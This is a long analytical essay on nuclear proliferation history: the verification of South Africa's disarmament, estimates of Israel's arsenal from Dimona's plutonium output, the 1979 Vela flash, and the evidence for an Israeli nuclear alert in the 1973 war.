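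Sanctions had mixed effects. Stumpf argues that American nuclear sanctions pushed South Africa towards the bomb. The United States cut off fuel for the country's research reactor and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. It also refused to release uranium it had enriched for the Koeberg power station, but still demanded payment for the enrichment. Stumpf thinks the United States lost what little leverage it had. But these disputes cannot explain why the programme began, because South Africa had already approved a test site when they started.

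The wish to escape isolation explains the end of the programme better. Barletta and Ellington cite a newspaper account in which de Klerk told his senior advisers in September 1989 that South Africa had to dismantle both apartheid and the nuclear programme to rejoin the international community. Giving up the bombs alone would have achieved much less. In April 1988 the CIA noted that apartheid was the main reason for the country's exclusion, so joining the NPT would not guarantee the usual benefits, though it still expected South Africa to find the limited gains worthwhile. Botha never joined the treaty, but de Klerk, who was prepared to negotiate an end to white rule, did so within two years, which suggests that the change of president mattered a good deal. De Klerk also met little resistance. According to Kelley, the armed forces did not object.

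A less flattering explanation is that de Klerk's government did not want a Black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. The timing fits this explanation. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, the day before de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. He signed the order to destroy the bombs about two weeks after Nelson Mandela left prison. Officials later destroyed the programme's papers before the ANC could share power.

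But South Africa had to give up its bombs to join the NPT, no matter who was going to govern it. It also kept the enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to replace. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* reported in February 1993 that Pretoria had asked the United States to buy the uranium, which fits the suspicion about the ANC better. But Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that the country still holds highly enriched uranium. Fear of the ANC may have hastened the decision to disarm, but the evidence that it caused the decision is mostly the timing.

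### Taking the bombs apart

De Klerk kept the dismantling top secret. Stumpf's committee had members from the Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the armed forces, and a retired nuclear physicist, Wynand Mouton, audited the work. According to Barletta and Ellington, technicians could have removed half of every bomb first, which would have disabled the arsenal quickly, or taken the bombs apart one at a time. De Klerk chose the slower method, which left South Africa with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Mouton thought it would also help the staff get used to the idea of disarming.

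Armscor began dismantling the first bomb in July 1990. It removed the uranium cores, melted them down and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation between March and September 1991. Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June, just before South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July. But the last of the uranium didn't leave Armscor until the night of 5 September, so South Africa still had bomb-grade uranium at its weapons plant for its first eight weeks as a treaty member. By the time it signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September, Armscor had decontaminated the plant, which also removed traces that inspectors might have used.

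On 30 October South Africa gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities. It listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium but no weapons. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that outside observers correctly guessed where the uranium had come from. South Africa had no legal duty to disclose its origin, because the NPT applies only from the day a country joins. Stumpf says the government considered announcing the programme at the time but decided against it, because it feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq and because political strife at home made an admission harder.

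### Why the uranium did not add up

Inspectors normally check whether the material a country has declared is there. In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to establish whether South Africa's declaration was complete, which is harder. The inspectors therefore had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the Y-plant had made since 1978.

They began with a material balance. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around but does not create any, so the amount fed into a plant must equal the amount that comes out:

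uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If inspectors know the feed, waste and losses, they can calculate the product and compare it with what the country has declared. The difficulty at the Y-plant was the waste, depleted uranium that filled more than 270 cylinders. Together, the cylinders held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. Because depleted uranium has little value, the staff had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or measured them accurately.

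In a simplified calculation, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the waste's recorded uranium-235 content could hide enough uranium for a bomb. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that South Africa appeared to have enriched more than 800 pounds of uranium, or about 360 kilograms. If all of it was 90 per cent uranium-235, and the plant used natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and left waste containing 0.40 per cent, there would be about 103 tonnes of waste. That waste would hold 413 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 324 kilograms in the product. If the waste really contained 0.35 per cent, about 52 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for, enough to make 57 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium. NTI estimates that each South African bomb used 50 to 60 kilograms.

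The losses were uncertain too. Some uranium reacted with the process gas and the plant's materials, and the runaway reaction of August 1979 consumed more. The plant had also enriched some uranium to lower levels for reactor fuel, and the inspectors had to count that separately.

In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that anything was missing from the inventory, but they found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balance at both the Y-plant and a larger plant that made fuel for Koeberg.

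### The argument in Washington

American intelligence agencies had doubted the declaration before South Africa made it. The day after South Africa joined the NPT, the CIA judged that the government had probably not decided whether to declare all its highly enriched uranium, and that it might keep a stockpile of weapon components.

The main dispute was between the Nonproliferation Center, which served the director of the CIA, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Richelson traces it through the bureau's memoranda. In March 1992 the bureau responded to a CIA assessment that apparently questioned whether the declaration was complete. The bureau preferred to wait, because South Africa had reportedly kept poor operating records and more information was arriving. In August it wrote a dissenting footnote to a paper by a working group at the center, arguing that a firm conclusion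 would be premature. The next month it complained that the center had shortened the footnote in a way that weakened its argument.

In December 1992 the bureau also thought that any undeclared uranium, if it existed, was more likely to have been transferred to another country than hidden underground, which it called a remote possibility. The released documents mostly give the bureau's side, so it is hard to judge the strength of the Nonproliferation Center's evidence.

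The suspicions became public in January 1993, when the White House told Congress, a day before President George Bush left office, that it had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with the treaty. In February, the new CIA director, James Woolsey, expressed concern about the declaration's accuracy.

Barletta and Ellington report that in October 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs of weapons work in an abandoned building at Pelindaba, where they discovered equipment for nuclear experiments and uranium metalworking. The CIA thought press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad had probably forced de Klerk to make his speech of 24 March 1993.

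Doubts remained after the speech. Five days later the CIA wrote that South Africa might not have listed all the uranium it had produced. The ANC also doubted that the government had accounted for all the bomb-grade material, and asked it to stop destroying bomb components.

### How the IAEA checked the past

De Klerk invited the IAEA to inspect the former weapons programme, and it sent teams of about a dozen people in April, June and August 1993. Many of the inspectors had come from inspections in Iraq and expected to be lied to, but Kelley recalls that the tension lasted only a day or two. The government let them visit every site they asked to see and interview the people who had worked there, but did not let them investigate foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley thinks neither limit prevented the team from confirming that the bombs were gone. The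 ban on asking about suppliers did leave open the question of foreign help, about which the ANC had asked for more detail.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains how the inspectors narrowed the gap in the uranium balance. They went through many thousands of Y-plant operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and questioned the staff about particular episodes. They also used the records to estimate the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. This estimate was a useful second check because it depended on how long and how well the plant had run, as well as on what was in the waste cylinders. The inspectors found it "reasonable to conclude" that both the uranium balance and the plant's capacity were consistent with the declaration.

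They wrote "reasonable to conclude" because the remaining gap was within the normal uncertainty of old plant records. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved, but it was less worrying because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* instead attributes the improvement to inspectors having added previously unreported uranium from the weapons. The IAEA's own report mentions no such uranium. It says that all the weapons uranium was already under safeguards when the 1991 agreement took effect.

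Inspectors also had to establish what had happened to the bombs, which no longer existed. They compared the surviving records and parts:

| What they checked | What they found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor | Records showed that all of it had gone back to the Atomic Energy Corporation | The original cores, which Armscor had melted down |
| Natural and depleted uranium used in experiments | The amount returned matched summary records | Records of how much Armscor had received. Officials had treated it as ordinary metal |
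| Other parts of the deliverable bombs | Identification numbers on surviving parts matched the records | Many of the parts themselves |
| Other parts of Melba, the 1979 demonstration device | Log books of how engineers had built the completed devices | Any record of how they had taken it apart |

The inspectors visited the Circle plant, the explosives test sites and the vaults where the bombs had been stored. At one firing site they unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium, which they attributed to contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. In July 1993 they watched Armscor fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete, so that restoring the shafts would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

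These checks make a substantial secret arsenal unlikely. They could not completely rule out one extra core, because the audit of the bombs covered only recorded uranium. To check for unrecorded uranium, the inspectors depended on their reconstruction of the Y-plant's output.

Later events have supported the State Department's caution. By 2006, Richelson writes, no evidence had emerged that the declaration was deceptive. The majority governments in power since 1994 had little reason to protect a lie told by the apartheid government. In 2010 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Still, the Nonproliferation Center had good reason to be suspicious in 1992, because South Africa was hiding that it had built bombs, even if it wasn't hiding uranium.

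### What the secrecy cost

South Africa made its honesty harder to prove by dismantling its bombs before it invited inspectors. Inspectors present in 1990 could have weighed and sampled each core before Armscor melted it. Instead, they had to rely on what Kelley calls "circumstantial secondary data". De Klerk made verification harder still by ordering the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993, a week before his speech. Destroying the weapon drawings was defensible, and the IAEA team recommended destroying those that remained. But the government could have first shown the drawings to inspectors cleared to see weapon designs.

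Stumpf complains that foreign governments put unnecessary pressure on South Africa during the investigation, and that this could have derailed the process. South Africa's secrecy was partly to blame for that pressure, because for 17 months after it submitted the inventory, it asked other governments to trust its uranium figures while refusing to say what the uranium had been for.

Earlier openness would not have solved every problem. Even if inspectors had watched South Africa dismantle all six bombs, they would still have needed to know whether the Y-plant had made enough uranium for another. The poorly measured waste that made this hard to establish dated from years before de Klerk took office.

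## How large is Israel's arsenal, and has Israel tested a weapon?

Most recent estimates put Israel's arsenal at about 90 nuclear warheads. Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published that figure on 10 November 2026, and according to The Jerusalem Post, it has not changed since the federation's 2021 estimate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also counts about 90 as of January 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) divides SIPRI's total into 30 bombs for aircraft, 50 warheads for Jericho missiles and 10 for cruise missiles on submarines. Kristensen is an author of both organisations' estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

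Other published figures are much higher. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) lists a Russian estimate of 130 to 200 weapons and an estimate of 200 from former American secretary of state Colin Powell, along with claims that Israel already had about 400 by the late 1990s. Powell had seen classified intelligence in office, but he may have been repeating a number from public sources.

### From reactor power to warheads

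Analysts start with the plutonium that the Dimona reactor could have made. Albright (2015), in *Israel’s Military Plutonium Inventory*, uses this formula:

plutonium (grams) = reactor power (megawatts) × days × capacity factor × grams of plutonium per megawatt-day

Power here means the reactor's heat output. The capacity factor accounts for shutdowns for refuelling or repairs, and Albright assumes it is 60 to 80 per cent. He also assumes that the reactor produces 0.95 to 0.97 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day and that each warhead uses three to five kilograms.

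With middle values, a 70-megawatt reactor would make 70 × 365 × 0.70 × 0.96, or about 17,200 grams of plutonium a year, enough for four warheads of four kilograms each. The table repeats the calculation for four power levels from the literature, as if the reactor had run at each one for the 51 years from 1964 to 2014.

| Reactor power | Where the figure comes from | Plutonium per year | Total over 51 years | Warheads at 4 kg each |
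|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 MW | The IAEA's listing | 6.4 kg | 325 kg | 81 |
| 40 MW | The reactor's early years, in most analyses | 9.8 kg | 500 kg | 125 |
| 70 MW | The probable maximum, according to US government specialists | 17.2 kg | 876 kg | 219 |
| 150 MW | Vanunu's evidence, taken literally | 36.8 kg | 1,876 kg | 469 |

The assumed power of the Dimona reactor alone changes the estimate of Israel's arsenal almost sixfold. The lowest power figure is the easiest to dismiss, because Manes Pratt, Dimona's director, told American visitors in 1961 that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, which suggests a capacity of about 40 megawatts. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production* adds that Israel had persuaded France to make the cooling circuits three times larger than the official rating required. Israel could therefore raise the power later without adding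 circuits that might attract attention.

Albright ran the formula many times on a computer, drawing the reactor's power, up to 70 megawatts, and the other values from their ranges. The middle result was 660 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2014, enough for about 165 weapons, but the full range was 90 to 290 weapons. He then assumed that Israel had deployed 30 per cent fewer weapons than the middle figure, or 115.

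### Vanunu's two answers

Albright notes that before 1986, analysts commonly thought Israel's weapons programme was smaller than Vanunu's evidence later suggested. If the reactor had still been running at its early power of 40 megawatts, it would have made about ten kilograms of plutonium a year.

Mordechai Vanunu had worked in the underground plant that separated the plutonium, and Israel later imprisoned him for his disclosures. He said the plant produced nine 130-gram plutonium "buttons" a week for about 35 weeks a year. That comes to 40 kilograms a year, about four times what the reactor would have made at 40 megawatts. The *Sunday Times* calculated that this was enough for ten bombs a year. The Wisconsin Project later used Vanunu's rate to estimate that Israel could have had up to 870 kilograms of plutonium by 1994, enough for about 175 bombs.

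Producing 40 kilograms of plutonium a year would have required a far more powerful reactor than anyone had thought, about 160 megawatts using Albright's middle values. He considers the evidence for such a high power insufficient. A former head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission also told him in the 1990s that plutonium was harder to produce than many people think, though an Israeli official had an obvious interest in lower estimates.

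Vanunu's own notes also support a lower figure. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, used his description of the liquid flowing through one part of the plant, which contained about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre and normally flowed at 20.9 litres an hour. The plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year, so it would have separated 21 kilograms of plutonium a year.

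They suggest that Vanunu counted the buttons correctly but that some contained old plutonium, which Israel was recycling from earlier weapons into new designs. This is only a hypothesis, and Vanunu also reported flow rates well above normal, which would suggest more than 21 kilograms. But producing 40 kilograms a year would have required more uranium in the core and more power than they think the reactor's design could practically allow. Satellite photographs from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, which is also evidence against a very large increase in power, although Israel could have improved the equipment inside them.

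Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin still estimate a higher reactor power than Albright does. In their reconstruction, the reactor ran at 39 megawatts until 1970, 71 until 1976 and 86 after that. Plutonium production doubled from 10 to 20 kilograms a year in the early 1970s. If production stayed at that rate, Israel would have made as much as 1,070 kilograms by the end of 2020. They prefer an estimate of 830 kilograms, give or take 100, because Israel probably needed less new plutonium after the 1980s.

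So later analysts halved Vanunu's figure for the rate of production, to about twice the reactor's early output. They have not similarly lowered their assessment of the weapons' quality. His photographs and descriptions convinced many experts that Israel was making tritium and working on more advanced designs, including thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission bomb sets off a larger fusion explosion.

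### Why the estimates stop at 90

Israel has enough plutonium for many more than 90 warheads. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports that Kristensen and Knight-Boyle cite a stock of 800 to 1,000 kilograms at the start of 2025, enough for 160 to 250 warheads. They think Israel has kept some of it as a strategic reserve.

Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 90 weapons depends heavily on a count of the aircraft and missiles that could carry them. *Israeli nuclear forces*, their contribution to SIPRI's 2024 assessment, describes what appear to be 23 caves or bunkers for Jericho missiles at the Sdot Micha air base. Each seems to have two entrances, so it might hold two mobile launchers. That would make 46 launchers, close to the 50 missile warheads in SIPRI's estimate. Kristensen and Korda also think a limited supply of tritium would keep Israel from building hundreds of warheads.

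This is a sensible way to estimate an arsenal that nobody can inspect, but it involves much guesswork. The analysts assume one warhead per missile and a nuclear role for only some of Israel's F-15 and F-16 aircraft. The submarine warheads are even less certain, because reports that the submarines carry nuclear missiles are unconfirmed, and the government of Germany, which built the submarines, has denied that they can. If the reports are wrong, the total falls to about 80. It would rise if Israel had spare warheads or more launchers than satellite images show. The estimate has stayed at 90 for years, which may mean that the arsenal is stable, or only that analysts have learned nothing that would change their estimate.

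The claim of 400 weapons by the late 1990s is much harder to defend. Even in Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's maximum case, Israel had made only about 650 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1999, or 1.6 kilograms for each of 400 warheads. Vanunu's rate of 40 kilograms a year from 1977 onwards would raise that to 2.8 kilograms per warhead, still below Albright's range. RECNA (2021), a nuclear research centre at Nagasaki University, notes that a sophisticated weapon may need only two to four kilograms, so 400 was not physically impossible. But Israel would have had to produce plutonium at the higher rate, use unusually small cores, and turn nearly all its plutonium into weapons.

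Israel may also have about 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it is suspected of obtaining illicitly from the United States by 1965. At RECNA's figure of 12 to 18 kilograms per bomb, that would add at most 25 weapons.

### The new building at Dimona

Construction near the Dimona reactor has raised the question of whether Israel plans to make more plutonium. Researchers at the International Panel on Fissile Materials noticed the work in satellite images in February 2021 (Kim, 2021, *New Work Underway at Israeli Nuclear Site*). It has since become the largest construction project at the site in decades, with access tunnels and an excavation several storeys deep. Images from 2026 show a new circular structure with about the same diameter as the existing reactor.

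In September 2025 the Associated Press showed seven experts earlier images of the construction at Dimona. All seven linked the work to the nuclear weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association, but only three concluded that Israel was building a heavy-water reactor. One of them, Jeffrey Lewis, said the evidence was circumstantial but that it was hard to imagine the building being anything else. The other main possibility, according to the Associated Press' *Construction intensifies at Israel’s suspected nuclear site*, is a weapons assembly plant. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle, who have seen images of the circular structure, say there is still no evidence that it is a reactor. The headline of Bar's article, *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center*, therefore overstates what the images show.

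A replacement reactor would make sense because the present one has run since the early 1960s and is nearing the end of its intended life. Israeli officials have said they want to keep it running until 2040, however, and the work might be meant to extend its life.

A new reactor would not prove that Israel wants more warheads, because Israel needs a steady supply of tritium to maintain the ones it has. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that 100 warheads with ten grams of tritium each would lose 55 grams a year, and that Dimona can make 50 to 60. They think plutonium may now be little more than a by-product of making tritium there.

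Inspectors could check whether Israel has stopped separating plutonium without entering the weapons buildings. They would look for krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant separates plutonium from used fuel, and its absence would show that Israel had stopped. Israel has no obligation to allow this, since it is outside the NPT and the IAEA has no right to inspect Dimona.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

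Early on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash of light. Dilawar, in *The only mystery about Israel's nukes is when they might be used*, places the flash midway between Africa and Antarctica. An atmospheric nuclear explosion normally produces two flashes. The first comes from the glowing shock wave, which briefly hides the hotter fireball behind it. As the shock wave cools, it becomes transparent, and the fireball shines through in a second, longer flash.

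South Africa was the first suspect because the flash occurred in its region and foreign governments had caught it preparing a test site only two years earlier. American officials initially treated the event as a real explosion. NTI cites a National Security Council memorandum of 22 October titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event".

Two groups of scientists then disagreed about what the satellite had detected. A panel sponsored by the CIA concluded that it was probably a nuclear test, according to documents that William Burr and Avner Cohen published in 2016. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that it probably was not. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different strengths for the second flash, a difference the panel thought a distant explosion would not cause. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid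 had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer challenged this explanation in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). The satellite's sensors had also disagreed during the second flash of every confirmed explosion it had recorded, although in 1979 the disagreement began earlier. Debris from a collision would mostly have flown out of the sensors' view. Wright and De Geer concluded that an ageing satellite had detected a nuclear explosion.

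In a second article in 2018, De Geer and Wright considered evidence that did not come from the satellite. Some Australian sheep had iodine-131 in their thyroid glands soon after the flash. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, and half of it decays in eight days, so it could not have been left over from tests years earlier. They found that the sheep had grazed where the wind could have carried fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean. Underwater microphones had also picked up sounds that the US Naval Research Laboratory thought came from an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa.

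Neither finding is conclusive. The amounts of iodine were small, and American aircraft that searched for radioactive debris found none. The laboratory's full report is still classified, so De Geer and Wright relied on letters and other documents that described it. But the light, the sound and the iodine all fit an explosion at roughly the same time and place, whereas the meteoroid explains only the light.

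### Was it an Israeli test?

If the flash was a nuclear explosion, South Africa could hardly have supplied the bomb, because it did not have enough enriched uranium for one until two months later.

Israel had the plutonium and a technical reason to test. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think it was then developing thermonuclear weapons and small battlefield ones, both of which would have used tritium to boost a fission explosion. Such designs are hard to trust without a test. Israel's missile and tritium dealings with South Africa make it plausible that South Africa helped with a test at sea. Dilawar cites the Federation of American Scientists' account that US intelligence believed at the time that Israel had tested a weapon with South African help. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted the test.

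But no Israeli or South African participant has given a confirmed account of a test, and no released document contains an order for one. A test would also have been a serious political risk for Israel, because it would have broken both its non-introduction pledge and the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which Israel had joined. Carter's government had a political reason to avoid finding that Israel had tested a weapon, because it had helped Egypt and Israel sign a peace treaty six months earlier. That does not show that politics influenced Ruina's panel, and whether the panel's argument about the sensors is right depends on the technical evidence.

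In his 2015 calculation, Albright put the chance that the test took place at 50 per cent, but Wright and De Geer had not yet published either article. Their work makes an explosion more likely than not, and Israel is the strongest candidate. Whether Israel tested hardly affects estimates of the arsenal's size, since a single test would have used only three to five kilograms of plutonium. It matters more for judging the weapons' reliability, because Israel has no other known nuclear test.

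### What opacity still hides

Despite Israel's silence, outsiders know that the arsenal exists and where its plutonium comes from. They can also estimate the amount of plutonium to within a factor of about two. They know far less about how much of it Israel has made into weapons, how powerful those weapons are and whether any are on submarines. Kristensen and Korda also don't know where Israel stores the warheads.

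Warheads are easier to hide than a reactor, which takes years to build and gives off steam that satellites can photograph. Israel can move a few kilograms of plutonium from a reserve into a bomb without any change that satellites would see.

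## Did Israel ready nuclear weapons in the 1973 war?

Israel probably raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable missiles in the first days of the October 1973 war, but the evidence is thin, and at least one scholar thinks it did not. There is better evidence that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted to prepare a nuclear demonstration and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused.

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. By the next afternoon the Egyptian army had crossed the Suez Canal with hundreds of tanks, and Syria held more than half of the Golan Heights, a few kilometres from Israeli towns in the Galilee. Dayan visited both fronts and came back talking about the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel. Israel Hayom (2019), an Israeli newspaper, quotes declassified transcripts that show how pessimistic he was.

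### Three stories about an alert

*The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) starts with an April 1976 article in *Time* magazine. The article reported that Dayan gave Meir a similar warning on the night of 8 October, and that she let him activate the nuclear weapons. According to *Time*, Israel assembled 13 bombs in an underground tunnel over 78 hours and rushed them to air force units, but the fighting turned in Israel's favour before anyone set the triggers.

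Seymour Hersh, the journalist who reported the fake control room at Dimona, gave a more alarming account in his 1991 book *The Samson Option*. He wrote that Meir's inner cabinet decided on 8 October to arm missiles and eight aircraft, and to tell Washington so that it would send weapons. Hersh called this "nuclear blackmail" and added that Israel expected Soviet intelligence to notice the alert and warn Egypt and Syria not to cross Israel's pre-1967 borders. If he was right, Israel used the catalytic deterrence that South Africa only planned.

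*Time* and Hersh both relied on anonymous sources, and Hersh made mistakes. He wrote that an American KH-11 satellite photographed the missile launchers, but the United States did not launch its first KH-11 until 1976.

William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the US National Security Council staff during the war, gave a more modest account in his 1991 review of Hersh's book. He wrote that American officials knew Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. Nobody had told him what warheads they carried, but he thought it made little sense to put conventional ones on such inaccurate missiles. He doubted that Israel had made any explicit threat. Quandt (2023) says in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that he saw the intelligence report on about 8 or 9 October, that nobody discussed it in any meeting he attended, and that nobody has managed to find it since.

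### Dayan's proposal

The best account of what Israel's leaders discussed comes from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili. Cohen (2008) recorded it in *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen*, about ten months before Azaryahu died. Azaryahu waited in the corridor outside Meir's office during the discussion. The two men went to eat straight afterwards, and Galili told him what had happened in the meeting.

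By his account, the meeting was breaking up and the chief of staff, David Elazar, had already left. Dayan put his hand on the door handle and said, as if as an afterthought, that Israel should prepare the option of a nuclear demonstration. Dayan had invited Shalheveth Freier, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was sitting outside. He said that if Meir let Freier start the preparations now, Israel could carry out a later decision within minutes instead of half a day.

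Galili and Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, objected strongly. Both had argued for conventional forces in Ben-Gurion's 1962 debate. They told Meir that reserve units were on their way to the Golan and would soon change the balance there, so there was no reason to panic. Meir told Dayan to forget it, and he accepted her decision but was not convinced. Galili feared Dayan might not pass the message on, so he went back to make sure Freier heard it from Meir herself.

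This is second-hand testimony, given 35 years later by a 91-year-old man, and some of its details are wrong. Cohen (2013), in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, compared it with the official minutes of a meeting on 7 October. The minutes show that Elazar arrived only near the end, and that the ministers' discussion of sending Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, to the northern front took place at a different meeting. Azaryahu could not remember the date, but Cohen settled on 7 October because the minutes fit the rest of the account. The formal meeting ended at 4:20 p.m. and the note-taking stopped, which left Meir alone with her three senior ministers.

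Other records support the main point. Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, cites Bar-Lev's notes on what Meir told him that Sunday: Dayan wanted to retreat on both fronts and, if that failed, to use "non-conventional means". Galili also kept notes, which Ynetnews published for the war's fiftieth anniversary in *'If that doesn't help, resort to extreme measures'*. According to these notes, Dayan told Meir that Israel might need to be ready with "Dostrovsky's things", a reference to Freier's predecessor, and Galili wondered whether Dayan had gone mad.

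The notes differ from Azaryahu's account on an important point. In the notes, Meir told Freier, "Nothing without my approval." Her instruction would stop Freier from acting on Dayan's word alone, but it is less final than telling him to forget the idea. It also does not show what happened to any preparations already under way.

Nobody has explained what Dayan meant by a demonstration. Israel had already drawn up a plan for one in 1967. Cohen thinks an underground explosion would have taken more than half a day to set up and might not have impressed Cairo or Damascus. He guesses that Dayan meant exploding a bomb at high altitude over empty desert, after dark, so that people in both capitals would see it. He also estimates that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons at the time and probably stored them unassembled, which would explain why Dayan wanted to start preparing early.

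### What the CNA study found

Colby and Cohen wrote their 2013 study with three colleagues at CNA, a federally funded American research organisation. They spent almost a year searching open and classified US archives, interviewed former officials, and held a workshop for participants and experts.

Colby and colleagues gave the most weight to government documents from the time and to first-hand accounts by people whose jobs would have given them access to the facts. They asked whether each witness had been consistent and whether the witness had any reason to lie. They treated unsourced reports such as Hersh's only as hints that something might have happened. When several explanations fitted the evidence, they preferred the one that needed the fewest unusual assumptions.

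The researchers had incomplete evidence. They did not search the Soviet, Egyptian and Syrian archives, because they had limited money and judged the archives unlikely to yield much. Their access to Israeli documents and officials was patchy, because Israel discourages even retired officials from discussing the subject. No official record exists of Dayan's proposal, because he made it after the note-taking had stopped.

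The American search produced no document about an Israeli nuclear alert, and Quandt was the only official interviewed who remembered an alert. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1973, did not remember one, although he said he would give Quandt an "A grade" for reliability. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, rejected the story, as did his deputy, Brent Scowcroft.

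Colby and colleagues still believed Quandt because he was on the distribution list for nearly all the important papers and had nothing obvious to gain. Two Israelis had also come close to supporting him. Shimon Peres denied that Israel had readied the missiles but said there might have been "an operational check". Yuval Ne'eman, Dayan's liaison with the Americans during the war, said it would be normal in wartime to make strategic missiles more ready, whatever their warheads.

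They concluded that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear forces, most likely its Jericho missiles, and that American intelligence probably noticed. They believed the steps were precautionary, not meant as a signal to anyone, and had no significant effect on American decisions.

The study's claim about intentions is its weak point. The study also calls it "quite possible" that Dayan ordered the steps without Meir's approval, and says he may have meant them as a signal to Washington. Some Israelis had heard a rumour that he discussed the nuclear forces on a telephone line he knew the Americans were tapping. The study can therefore reasonably conclude that Meir's government sent no signal, but not that Dayan sent none.

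### A display for Soviet satellites

In a separate episode on about 17 October, when the war had turned in Israel's favour, American reconnaissance found Soviet-made Scud missiles in the Nile Delta, on vehicles of a type that analysts associated with nuclear warheads. The Americans showed Ne'eman the photographs. Elazar then ordered a Jericho battery into the open without camouflage. Ne'eman later explained that Elazar expected Soviet satellites to photograph it and Moscow to tell Cairo.

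Israel showed its missiles as a signal but said nothing about their warheads, so Egypt had to guess what they carried. This suited Israel's policy of opacity. By Yitzhak Rabin's 1968 definition, Israel had still not introduced nuclear weapons, since it had neither tested one nor acknowledged having any.

The display may have been more convincing than Israel intended. Ynetnews quotes Dino Brugioni, an American photographic analyst, who said the CIA believed that the Jerichos carried nuclear warheads. But according to the article, the missile on show probably had a dummy warhead, and Cohen doubts that the Jericho was operational yet. Ynetnews also reports that the Soviet Union mistook the display for preparations to attack and ordered a missile brigade near Kyiv to aim at Israeli targets, including the Dimona reactor. The brigade's commander later said he had been ordered to fit conventional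 warheads, and American intelligence did not detect this at the time. The article does not identify the documents behind this story, so the story needs corroboration.

The war's best-known nuclear alert was American. On the night of 24 October, the United States raised the readiness of its forces worldwide after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to intervene in Egypt.

### Did Quandt confuse two events?

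Raz, then a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, argues that Israel did not raise its nuclear alert in the first days of the war. He thinks Quandt probably remembered the display of 17 October but placed it in the wrong week. He thinks it would be strange for every other American official to have forgotten such an alert and for no document to have survived. Quandt also gave different dates in different conversations. According to Ne'eman, Quandt told a conference in 1996 that Washington took the alert as a tacit demand for tanks and aircraft, which goes further than what Quandt wrote in 1991.

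Raz adds that if Quandt is right, either Azaryahu was wrong about Meir's refusal or Dayan went behind her back, and he sees no evidence for that. He also disputes the usual view that Dayan made his proposal in a panic. Dayan had publicly supported nuclear weapons for years, and believed that if Israel deterred its enemies openly, it could safely give back more of the land it had taken in 1967.

Raz is right that one man's memory is weak evidence, especially since Quandt first published his account 18 years after the event. But Raz's explanation does not fit well with Quandt's recollection of a report from electronic or signals intelligence, because Elazar staged the October display for cameras. A third possibility, besides a mistaken Azaryahu or a disobedient Dayan, is that officers checked the missiles routinely and did not think they needed Meir's permission. Raz accepts that a state may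 secure its launchers in an emergency, and he considers Ne'eman a reliable witness.

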